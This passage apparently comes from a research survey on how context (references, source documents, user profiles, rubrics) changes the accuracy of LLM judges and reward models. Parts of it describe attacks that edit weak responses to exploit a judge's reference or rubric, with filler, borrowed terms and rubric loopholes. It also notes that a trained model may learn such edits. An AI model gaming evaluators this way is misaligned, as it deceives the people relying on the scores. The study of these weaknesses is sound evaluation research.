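The reference answer worked better than the source material. Adding it to the source material raised balanced accuracy by 5 points, to about 0.90, still slightly below the reference alone. The very low false alarm rate is partly an artefact, because a correct answer here repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. Recall is a fairer comparison, and the reference led by only 3 points on that measure.

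From these two experiments, Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it specifies the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many acceptable outputs. Both results fit this rule, but two results can't establish it. HaluEval answers are also shorter than FRANK summaries, and the judge rated whole answers in one experiment and individual sentences in the other. Either difference could have contributed to the results. A better test would keep the task the same and compare questions that have one correct answer with questions that have several.

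Whether a reference helps may depend on whether it settles the question the judge has to decide, rather than on how many outputs are acceptable. On HaluEval, a reference answer works because it settles whether the answer is right. The judge on FRANK has to decide whether the article supports a sentence, and a reference summary fails because it doesn't settle that. If so, a reference could help with a long answer that has many good wordings, provided the judge uses it for a narrow enough criterion.

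In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used language models to label long answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The labelling model checked each answer's faithfulness against the retrieved passages and its correctness against an expert's reference answer. An answer to "Does Victoria protect against double jeopardy?" can be worded in many ways, but its conclusion is either right or wrong. Other models that repeated the labelling mostly agreed, but this does not show that the labels are right or that the reference answer improved them.

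The rule also assumes that the reference is correct. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train evaluators to check answers with and without a reference, as two separate tasks. They avoid having an evaluator write its own reference first. Citing Krumdick and colleagues, they warn that performance can fall severely if that reference is wrong. Producing an answer is also harder than checking one.

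When a question has a single correct answer, a builder may not need a learned evaluator, because a program can compare the response with the answer key. Such programs produced the correct reports in the revision experiment. But simple string matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the key. Xu and colleagues report that models trained with rewards from their evaluators performed up to 14.1% better than models trained with rewards from string matching.

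The evidence supports giving a judge a reference answer when someone has checked the reference and comparing the response with it is enough to judge the criterion. It also supports withholding a reference summary from a judge that is checking faithfulness to an article. Two datasets are not enough to show that references help only with single-answer questions.

### The question without the evidence

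On HaluEval, showing Gemini the question as well as the answer, with no evidence, raised its false alarm rate from 20% to 54%. Recall rose by only about 5 points, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 to 0.645. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that the question led the judge to infer an answer and then reject anything different. If so, the judge was in effect grading against a reference it had made up, which is the danger Xu and colleagues describe.

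The two prompts differed in wording as well as in whether they included the question, so the question may not explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 0.790 is also surprisingly high for a judge that wasn't given the question. Many of the hallucinated answers must be recognisable from their text alone, either because they read differently from the correct ones or because they state something false in any context. In ordinary use, wrong answers may lack these signs, and a judge without the question would then do much worse.

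On RAGTruth, adding the question without the source had a small effect, raising false alarms from 14.0 to 15.0 per error-free answer and lowering recall from 0.641 to 0.615. Removing the question is a poor remedy, since a judge usually needs it to tell whether an answer is relevant. Supplying the source material along with the question worked better. On HaluEval, this gave a false alarm rate of 15%, lower than with the answer alone.

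### Retrieved passages with irrelevant ones among them

Retrieval systems rarely return only the right document. To see how much the extra ones matter, Kumar and colleagues mixed the true source of each RAGTruth answer with documents that had nothing to do with it:

| What the judge saw | Recall |
|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 |
| The true source alone | 0.923 |
| The true source and 2 irrelevant documents | 0.903 |
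| The true source and 5 irrelevant documents | 0.887 |
| The true source and 10 irrelevant documents | 0.873 |

Adding irrelevant documents lowered the judge's performance by 2 to 5 points, and even with ten of them the judge kept about 85% of the gain from having the source. Leaving out the source hurts performance far more. Retrieving a few more passages is therefore probably worthwhile if it noticeably raises the chance of including the right one.

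This was a fairly easy test, however, because a document about an unrelated subject is easy to dismiss. Real search engines return near misses, such as last year's version of a policy or a statute from a neighbouring state. With such cases in mind, Franzone and colleagues built legal contexts that surrounded the supporting passage with nine others, chosen at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning. In half of the contexts they removed the supporting passage, so the best response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. An evaluator that always prefers an answer to a refusal gets those cases wrong.

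### ContextualJudgeBench

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, March 2025) released ContextualJudgeBench, the standard test of whether evaluators can use retrieved passages and source documents. The benchmark contains 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the context that the responses had to respect. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote or altered a response to give it a particular fault.

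Comparing responses on several criteria at once is ambiguous, because one response may be more complete and the other more faithful. The benchmark resolves this with a fixed order:

1. **Refusal.** If one response declines to answer and the other doesn't, the refusal wins when the context lacks the answer and loses when the context contains it.
2. **Faithfulness.** If both responses answer, the one that the context supports better wins.
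3. **Completeness.** If both are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. **Conciseness.** If both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

Someone with other priorities might order these differently and so disagree with some of the labels. This order suits a system whose users will rely on its answers, because a fuller answer isn't better if the extra part is invented.

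Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it picks the better response both times. Under this measure, called consistent accuracy, random guessing scores 25%. The best model at release, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. The best judge with specialised training, the 70-billion-parameter SFRJudge, scored 51.4%.

The judges reached some of those correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations six judges gave for their correct choices and check whether each choice was based on the right criterion. Accuracy was about 20 points lower on average when only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct. Most of the bad reasoning concerned completeness and conciseness. Telling a judge exactly which criterion to apply helped only a little, as did taking a majority vote among three judges or among ten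 verdicts from one judge.

Later studies report higher numbers, but many of them are on a different scale. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it, and random guessing scores 50%. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reached 75.2% with a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs that included retrieved documents. This is a clear improvement over the best existing scalar model it tested, which scored 59.7%, but the difference in scale makes it much harder to compare with o1.

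A reward model with an accuracy of 75.2% could be better or worse than o1, which gets 55.3% of pairs right in both orders. If a judge gets a share c of pairs right in both orders and a share s right in only one, its ordinary pairwise accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is c + s/2. For o1, c is 0.553 and s could be anything from 0 to 0.447, so its pairwise accuracy is between 55% and 78%.

Franzone and colleagues published the most recent scores in September 2026. They used 373 pairs from the benchmark, leaving out the longest, and chance was again 50%. Models not trained on such data scored between 46% and 62%. Their best model, Ministral-8B fine-tuned on 1,600 other pairs from the same benchmark and on legal pairs, scored 72.7%.

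The overall scores hide large differences between the criteria:

| Part of the benchmark | o1 (chance 25%) | RAGferee, 24B (chance 50%) | Fine-tuned Ministral-8B (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, context contains the answer | 96.0 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| Refusal, context lacks the answer | 48.4 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
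| Completeness, question answering | 48.4 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 65.3 | 44.7 |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3 | 76.5 | 96.0 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 57.0 | 84.6 |

On conciseness in question answering, o1 did worse than chance, while the fine-tuned Ministral was almost perfect. Both results may reflect response length rather than how well the models judge conciseness. The worse responses in that part average 281 tokens and the better ones 116, so always picking the shorter response would work well. LLM judges tend to favour longer responses. Franzone and colleagues score a response by adding up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which favours short responses because each additional word lowers the total. Their untrained models already scored between 78% and 92% on this part.

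None of these figures shows what the strongest current judges can do. The model behind the 55% dates from 2024, and neither later study tested a newer frontier model. The benchmark also doesn't measure the value of the context, because it has no version without it. It is most useful for finding weaknesses in a particular evaluator. For example, someone building a medical assistant that should decline when its documents don't contain the answer would look first at the part of the benchmark that tests such refusals. In tests by Coman and colleagues, Skywork, a widely used 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 8% on that part, meaning it preferred an unsupported answer to a refusal 92% of the time.

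## User history and profiles

A user's history seldom shows what that user wants now, because most of the old messages were about something else, whereas a source document usually establishes what a response had to respect. An evaluator judging for one person still needs to know something about that person, as Pitis and colleagues' pineapple pizza example showed. Developers therefore add a user profile to the prompt, as old messages, a written description or a short list of traits. Evaluators do very well when the prompt states what the user wants, and much worse when they must infer it from old messages.

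### Inferring a present need from old messages

An evaluator that uses a chat history has to find facts about the user, pick out the ones relevant to the current request and decide how much each should count. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared language models with human annotators on these steps and found problems with all of them. Most of its data came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

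Annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 of the facts that a language model had extracted from conversations. More than half were over-generalisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. In other cases, the model mistook the content of a task for information about the user. For example, it concluded from a request for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

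The five language models also marked 40% to 60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a new request, while each human annotator marked about 20%. A small Qwen3 model, for instance, rated a user's creativity as relevant to answering a factual question about music theory.

Zhang and colleagues then gave LLM judges only the facts that most annotators had found relevant, and asked them to compare a personalised response with a generic one. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalised response, the annotators' average was 3.18, while the judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open-weight judges favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions had little effect on the annotators' preferences.

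The judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 at most. But the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, perhaps because they were guessing on someone else's behalf. The inflated averages are therefore better evidence of a fault in the judges than the low correlations are.

A longer user history does not necessarily help. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), which concerns writing personalised answers rather than judging them, answer quality rose quickly with the first few history items and then levelled off.

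### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models and LLM judges can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 items contains a question, ten earlier posts by the person who asked it and two answers. The questions and posts come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also lists the points each person wanted an answer to cover. A retrieval model chose the ten posts that seemed most relevant to the question. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one answer that covered the listed points and one that avoided them. It was given the posts for both answers, so an evaluator can't identify the better one just by looking for references to the user's life.

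In one item, a doctoral student asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with their PhD. The listed points include communication with the supervisor and a comparison of possible methods. The better answer recommends an open conversation in which the student proposes a change of direction. The worse one suggests ways to make the research more interesting and barely mentions the supervisor.

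Ma and colleagues intended the two answers to differ only in how well they fit the user's criteria. Human raters gave the better-fitting answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for fit and the others about 1.5. But they also rated the better-fitting answers somewhat higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 versus 4.3 to 4.6. An evaluator with no information about the user can use that difference to pick the better-fitting answer.

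This may be part of why evaluators did better than chance without a profile. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72.4% of pairs about arts and entertainment, 75.9% about lifestyle and 75.5% about society and culture. Ma and colleagues' own explanation is that personal criteria overlap with what most people would want. For example, almost anyone who asks whether to tell a supervisor something wants advice about the supervisor. Writing style was also a clue, since simple classifiers trained only on style features were right 61% to 65% of the time.

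Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues pasted the user's ten posts into the prompt. They attribute the drop to train-test mismatch, which is plausible. But they did not test another user's posts or unrelated filler, so distraction or added length could also have contributed.

The information in a profile is still useful when it is explicit. Gemini 3 Flash reached 97.8%, 99.1% and 98.6% in the three subject areas when the prompt included the list of points the user wanted covered. That prompt also included the ten posts, so they did not prevent nearly perfect judgments, at least for this model.

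These scores overstate what an evaluator could gain from history alone. Gemini had written the better answers from the same list, so the judge only had to check which answer covered the list. The scores show that the labels are consistent, but not that anyone could derive the list from ten old posts.

Some of the list does seem predictable. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria. When evaluators read those criteria, they consistently recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains the reward model itself to take a similar step. Retraining reward models to read profiles directly had mixed results in Ma and colleagues' tests.

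### Judges that read a persona

A persona is a description of a user, such as a list of demographic traits, that a developer puts in the judge's prompt. With a persona, the judge doesn't have to read the user's old messages, but the description may leave out information relevant to the question. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this problem "persona sparsity". For example, a judge can infer little about which drinks someone likes from the fact that they are a doctor.

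They asked judges to predict real people's choices from such descriptions, on four datasets. PRISM records which chatbot responses people preferred, OpinionQA contains answers to opinion surveys, and Empathetic Conversations contains reactions to sad news articles. Personal Reddit pairs posts with facts about their writers. Dong and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to have the judge state its certainty on a scale from 1 to 100 and to trust only verdicts that reached 80. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best judge overall:

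| Dataset | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy when certain | Share of items where the judge was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 95% | 94% | 46% |
| PRISM | 73% | 90% | 12% |
| OpinionQA | 64% | 80% | 16% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59% | 4 of 4 correct | 1% |

The Personal Reddit dataset is easy because one option usually restates the persona, so the judge only has to match the two. On the other datasets, the verdicts that the judge marked as certain were much more accurate, but keeping only those left most items without a usable verdict. Whether this filter helps also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 was right on about 57% of OpinionQA questions whether or not it marked its verdict as certain.

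Given the same descriptions for 300 OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4. The low score is therefore due more to the descriptions than to the judge, and a better judge might not have helped much.

High accuracy with a persona doesn't show that the persona helped. Dong and colleagues repeated the PRISM test with only the user's religion in the persona. Their counts imply an accuracy of about 73%, the same as with the full description. They suggest that in many PRISM pairs one response is clearly better for any reader. On OpinionQA, reducing the persona to religion lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so the other traits carried some information there. The study had no condition without a persona, so it didn't measure the persona's full effect.

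Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, got an even weaker result on writing style. They used LaMP-4, a set of news headlines grouped by writer, and gave a small judge, Qwen3-4B, a description of each writer. The judge then chose which of two machine-written headlines suited the writer better, with an accuracy of 0.499, almost exactly chance. When it chose the best of 30 headlines through a knockout tournament, the winners were barely better than headlines picked at random.

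Zhang and He counted a choice as correct if the chosen headline shared more wording with the one the writer had published. This is a crude measure of style, because a headline can sound like the writer and use different words. They also gave a larger model samples of the writer's past work and had it score headlines from 1 to 10. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.099 with the wording measure, but it ranked the writer's real headline in the top five of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice the chance rate. The model may have picked up something about the writer, or the real headlines may have been better written.

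Zhang and He conclude that general-purpose models can't learn an individual's style from limited history. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a persona in the prompt did not make this small judge useful for choosing headlines. They did not test the judge without the persona, so the results can't show whether the persona made it worse.

### Preferences that judges overlook or misapply

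A judge with the full history can still fail to see that a response ignored it. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, measured this with 403 dialogues that a language model had written to a plan. The dialogues average 27 turns, usually cover two or three tasks and end with a new request. Each comes with one response that uses the history properly and one that contains a single deliberate error. The judge reads the dialogue and one response, then chooses among three verdicts:

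- **Right:** the response gives the user's earlier statements the influence they should have.
- **Under:** it ignores or underweights something that applies. In one dialogue, a user has said that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and the response recommends a gym's nutrition station for the child without mentioning it.
- **Over:** it uses something that doesn't apply or gives it too much weight. A user who rents out a holiday home has a strict cancellation policy for guests, and the response brings up that policy when she asks about booking a restaurant.

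Some errors are both overuse and underuse of a user's preferences. One user insists on fully online courses, then gets predictable working hours and says that hybrid courses are now fine. A response that still filters out hybrid courses overuses the old preference and underuses the new one, so Liu and colleagues accept either verdict.

Two human annotators and several LLM judges assessed the same 100 dialogues. Recall in this table requires the correct type of error:

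| | Recall on "under" errors (36) | Recall on "over" errors (40) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (mean) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Each annotator caught 34 of the 36 failures to use the history, while Kimi K2.5 caught 23. The annotators caught fewer cases of the opposite error than Kimi or GLM-5 did, though Kimi also flagged about a quarter of the correct responses. Compared with people, the judges are therefore weakest at noticing when a response leaves something out. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but withheld its separate results because of release restrictions, so 63.9% is the best published score but may not be the best they measured.

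Judges often detected an error in these responses but reported the opposite one. Across all five judges and all 130 responses with an "under" error, 26.6% of the verdicts were "over". The rate was still about 20% after Liu and colleagues removed responses that also contained a minor "over" error. They read all 173 "over" verdicts and found that every one cited something the user had said. The judges had found relevant material but misjudged its role, which may be why highlighting the relevant turns, or having the judge first fill in a table of the user's preferences, did little to help.

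A backward verdict could make an assistant worse if a developer used it as feedback. For example, an assistant that had ignored a user's peanut allergy would learn to pay less attention to the user's history.

The judges were much better at comparing two responses than at scoring one alone. When they saw the correct and faulty responses side by side, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the correct one received the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. A judge that is too unreliable to monitor individual responses might therefore still be useful to a developer who only needs to rank them. Accuracy in ordinary comparisons would probably be lower than 89.0%, because these pairs differ mainly in one deliberate error.

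### Missing turns and surplus turns

A long history might hurt through its length or through what it contains. Liu and colleagues separated the two on 50 of the dialogues by deleting different turns and running the judges again. In one version they deleted the turns that expressed the preference the response should follow, along with the assistant's replies to them. In another they deleted the same number of unrelated turns. The figures are averages over five judges:

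| What the judge saw | Errors recognised | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 64.4% | 12.4% |
| Full dialogue without some unrelated turns | 62.8% | 14.4% |
| Full dialogue without the relevant turns | 60.8% | 67.6% |
| The new request only | 46.0% | 20.8% |

Deleting the relevant turns raised false alarms by 55.2 points, while deleting as many unrelated turns changed them by only 2.0. If length had caused the errors in these dialogues, the judges should have done better after losing unrelated turns, but they did not. This result may not apply to a chat log that covers months, since even the full dialogues were short.

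Judges raised over three times as many false alarms when the user history was missing its crucial part as when they had no history. The likely reason is that a judge treats a preference mentioned in the response as made up by the assistant if it doesn't appear in a seemingly complete history, whereas a judge with only the request can't tell whether the preference is real.

Keeping only the latest messages to save space is therefore risky. On the full benchmark, judges that saw only the last six turns before the request had an average false alarm rate of 30.6%, compared with 22.1% for judges that saw only the request. In about two thirds of the dialogues, the user had last mentioned the relevant information at least nine turns earlier. The judges with six turns still recognised almost as many errors as those with the full history, so the problem would not have been visible from recall alone.

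### Short profiles of user traits

Very short profiles have produced the most encouraging results. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 evaluators on 800 pairs of responses from a Chinese AI assistant. The labels came from users' behaviour, either choosing between two responses or asking for a new one. The profile was a brief description based on seven traits, including age group, region, schooling and how often the user gave negative feedback.

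Hong and colleagues sorted the pairs by what made the better response better, with 200 pairs of each type:

| Why the user preferred the response | Average change in accuracy with the profile | Evaluators that improved |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's current state | −0.7 points | 6 of 19 |
| It met an unstated need | −1.9 points | 6 of 19 |
| It suited the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 19 of 19 |
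| It respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 10 of 19 |

Over all 800 pairs, the average gain was about 2.5 points, nearly all of it from style. The profile made some judges worse at recognising unstated needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 11.5 points and Hunyuan-3 lost 8.0. Both losses were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests but not after, while seven of the style gains remained significant.

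On the style pairs, the 18 general-purpose judges averaged 53.6% without profiles, barely above chance, and about 64% with them. Human annotators reached 80.7%, apparently without seeing any profile. Much of the judges' shortfall therefore came from a poor sense of which style people prefer in a given conversation, and knowledge of the individual user made up for only part of it.

Hong and colleagues also ran a placebo test in which their own trained evaluator compared responses that assistants had written with and without access to the user's profile. When the evaluator did not see the profile, it preferred the response written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, that share fell to 54.8%. With a scrambled profile, the shift was 57% smaller, so about 3 of the 7.7 points came from the mere presence of profile text. The test measures how the evaluator's preferences moved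 rather than its accuracy, since no user had chosen between these responses.

The two benchmarks don't establish why a short profile helps where raw posts hurt. The reason may be that someone has already interpreted the history, but the benchmarks also differ in many other ways. Hong and colleagues used Chinese conversations and real users' choices, while Ma and colleagues used answers written to satisfy or violate a list of criteria. Neither compared raw posts with a short description of the same user's traits on the same pairs.

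## Rubrics and long instructions

On Personalized RewardBench, judges were nearly perfect once the prompt listed the points the user wanted covered. A rubric is a similar list, but it usually has to serve many requests, so it can't be as precise. In most tests, a rubric changes a judge's accuracy by only a few percentage points, and a bad rubric can lower accuracy more than a good one raises it. The effect of length is harder to establish because long and short rubrics usually also differ in their criteria.

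### What a one-sentence criterion adds

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports that adding a task-specific criterion to the judge's prompt and averaging eight scores for each response raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 13.5 points, to 85.8%. Only a small part of the gain came from the criterion.

Each item in RewardBench 2 has a request and four responses, and the judge is right only if it scores the best response above the others. The standard prompt covers general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Lail and Markham added one sentence to this prompt, specific to the item's category. For safety items, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the response refuses harmful requests. They finalized the sentences before collecting any results.

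| Judge | One call | One call and the criterion | Eight calls | Eight calls and the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The 13.5-point difference is between Haiku's score with both additions and Sonnet's score with neither, so it also reflects a change of model. When the model stayed the same, adding the criterion raised the score by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Going from one call to eight raised it by about 10 points for both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet.

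Much of the criterion's benefit seems to have come from fewer ties, which count as errors on this test. With one call per response, GPT-5.4's ties fell from 20.4% of items to 17.4%, which matches the 3.0-point gain in accuracy. If these were all ties for first place, the criterion did not reduce outright mistakes, because the judge preferred a wrong response on 7.9% of items both with and without it.

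One criterion also failed in a way the averages don't show. The sentence for mathematics, which told the judge to focus on the logic, the steps and the final answer, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths items from 61.2% to 73.2% with one call. With eight calls, it lowered Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The instruction looks harmless, so reading the prompt would not reveal the problem. Builders have to retest a criterion for each judge and each kind of task.

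RewardBench 2 also labels every item with its category. In ordinary use, something has to categorize each request first, and a wrong category would give the judge the wrong criterion.

### Judges that ignore the criterion

A rubric can't help much if the judge mostly ignores it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations and had a language model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded each response under both versions. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA.

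Some of these failures may not be judge errors, because a response can fail both a criterion and its reversal. For example, a response that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". But the judge also did badly when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and swapped a response written to satisfy it for one written to violate it, with the verdict flipping in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

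They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because most responses will fail a criterion that demands an unusual detail, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and current judges probably follow criteria more closely. Reversing a few dozen criteria is an easy way to check, provided someone reads them to make sure exactly one version of each should pass.

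### Bad rubrics and good ones

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports two results that show how much rubric quality can matter. Rubrics generated naively by a language model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs that call for expert knowledge. Replacing generated rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 hard pairs.

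Both figures are hard to interpret. A score of 42.9% is below chance for a choice between two responses, so the scoring probably also penalised something else, such as verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. Part of the drop may reflect less consistent judgments. The 27% gain could be relative or in percentage points. It is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked hard ones. A rubric that a person writes for a single item can also come close to an answer key.

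Chen and colleagues give a plausible reason for the gap. Generated rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length, and to omit requirements a person would take for granted, such as that a plan be feasible and safe. According to the survey, using more computation to write the rubrics does not close the gap.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison by keeping the number of criteria fixed. They had a language model extract criteria from pairs of responses that people had compared, then merged similar ones. Their first rubric contained 20 criteria, chosen partly because they distinguished the responses in many pairs. But a criterion can distinguish two responses without predicting which one people prefer. For example, the responses in many pairs differ in length, yet people may prefer the longer one only about half the time.

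Their second rubric also had 20 criteria, but they kept only those on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges, two prompt formats and four datasets. Since both rubrics were the same length, the gain came from the content of the criteria. But with Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, even the better rubric did worse than no rubric.

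Expert criteria can also miss what experts value. The survey describes a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality (1 would mean the same order), while direct comparisons between pairs of documents reached 0.908. Comparing is often easier than scoring, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large is a good reason to check rubric scores against some direct comparisons.

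### ComplexEval

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ComplexEval to find cases where references and rubrics mislead a judge. Its basic part has 1,056 response pairs covering 12 kinds of task, including coding, translation and open questions. The original pairs had no references or rubrics, so language models wrote both. A typical rubric for open questions gave 45% of the weight to factual accuracy and divided the rest among completeness, clarity, style and originality.

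Six judges scored each response separately, with and without this material. GPT-4o-mini then edited the weaker response in each pair to exploit the reference or the rubric while keeping its faults. To imitate a reference, it borrowed a few terms and copied the way the answer was framed. To exploit a rubric, it added trivial facts, hedges and filler such as "Multiple factors exist". The table shows how many points of accuracy the reference or rubric added or removed:

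| Judge | Reference, original pairs | Reference, edited pairs | Rubric, original pairs | Rubric, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.67 | −0.47 | −0.25 | −0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.74 | −1.66 | +0.54 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.12 | −0.19 | +3.28 | −0.11 |
| QwQ-32B | +4.00 | −1.15 | +1.68 | −2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.57 | −4.50 | +0.40 | −2.21 |
| o4-mini | +2.75 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.14 |

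On the original pairs, references raised scores by an average of 3.0 points and rubrics by 1.0. On the edited pairs, references lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points and rubrics by 1.0. All twelve changes on the edited pairs were losses, but only one exceeds the roughly 3 points that a paired test of about 1,000 items can typically detect.

The edits lowered accuracy much more than the added context did. DeepSeek-V3 judged 69.2% of the original pairs correctly without a reference or rubric. On pairs edited to imitate the reference, it judged only 59.7% correctly, even though it still hadn't seen the reference. Showing it the reference lowered accuracy by another 1.7 points. The edits may have made the weaker responses look better to any reader, or even improved some of them, in which case the labels were out of date.

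Li and colleagues also designed the test to find harm. They wrote the attacks, ran a pilot to see which kinds of task the attacks affected most, and sampled more heavily from those. The results therefore show that references and rubrics can be exploited, but not how often this happens with ordinary responses. The risk is greater when a judge supplies rewards for training, because the model being trained may learn to make similar edits itself.

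### Five biases

The advanced part of ComplexEval has 400 harder samples: Olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play based on characters from books. Here a person had written most of the reference material and criteria, and each attack targeted one of five suspected biases. In mathematics, an attack succeeded if the judge located the error in the original solution but not in the edited one. In the other two tasks, it succeeded if the score rose by more than a set amount. The table gives one example of each bias, with the results for DeepSeek-R1:

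| Bias | Example of an edit | Success rate | Rate without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: the judge favours a response that looks like the reference | Rewrite a faulty solution in the style of the official one and keep its errors | 32% | 8% |
| Solution fixation: the judge favours the reference's approach or content | Add the main events of a highly ranked story to another story | 53% | 8% |
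| Stereotype amplification: background material strengthens a stereotype | Make a character described as cunning behave cunningly where the scene doesn't call for it | 20% | 13% |
| Criteria loophole: the judge overlooks faults that the rubric doesn't list | Adjust a role-play dialogue to fit the criteria without really improving it | 25% | 13% |
| Criteria entanglement: a high score on one criterion raises the others | Remove repetition from a dialogue but leave the characters' behaviour alone | 21% | 13% |

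The last column shows that scores sometimes moved enough to count as a success even without an attack. The two biases that involve imitating a reference exceed that baseline most clearly. Format bias was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which no longer identified the error in 55% of restyled solutions, compared with 8% of unedited ones.

One of the edited stories shows why the other results are harder to interpret. In the original, a traveller takes shelter in a mysterious design studio and talks to its landlord. In the edited version, the landlord has a name, and the traveller is a troubled woman who arrives with a blank journal and leaves with its pages filled. QwQ-32B gave the original 5.2 and the edited version 6.8. Li and colleagues call the new version cruder and see the higher score as a bias, but a reader could reasonably prefer a story with a more definite character. Removing repetition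 from a dialogue may also improve it, so a higher score after that edit isn't always a mistake.

In another of their examples, the judge marked down a simulated Katniss from *The Hunger Games* for asking questions in a dialogue with President Snow, because she is almost silent in the original scene. Li and colleagues say the judge relied too heavily on the reference. But one of the rubric's criteria was to penalise reactions that contrast with those in the original, so the judge was partly following instructions. A builder who wants the judge to accept other good versions of a scene should first remove that criterion.

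These tests compared edited samples with unedited ones. They didn't compare judges with and without the reference or rubric, so they can't show how much of each effect either one caused.

Models trained to reason at length were often more vulnerable. On the edited pairs in the basic part, DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 3.4 points when given both the reference and the rubric, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3. Li and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to compare a response with the reference point by point.

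Better wording can close some loopholes in a rubric. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses that would score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose, and had a second model check whether they did. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time against the first rubric. They then edited the criteria, for instance by capping the score of a response with a certain fault or by stating what the judge should not reward. The success rate fell only to 36.0%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. The checking model was also imperfect. When it flagged an exploit, human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time.

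### More criteria

If long rubrics overwhelmed judges, accuracy should fall as the number of criteria grows. The rubrics that Roy and colleagues tested show no such trend. They compared their own two with rubrics from five other methods, and averaged the results over the same judges, prompt formats and datasets:

| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 67.5% |
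| AgentEval | 4.0 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 68.1% |
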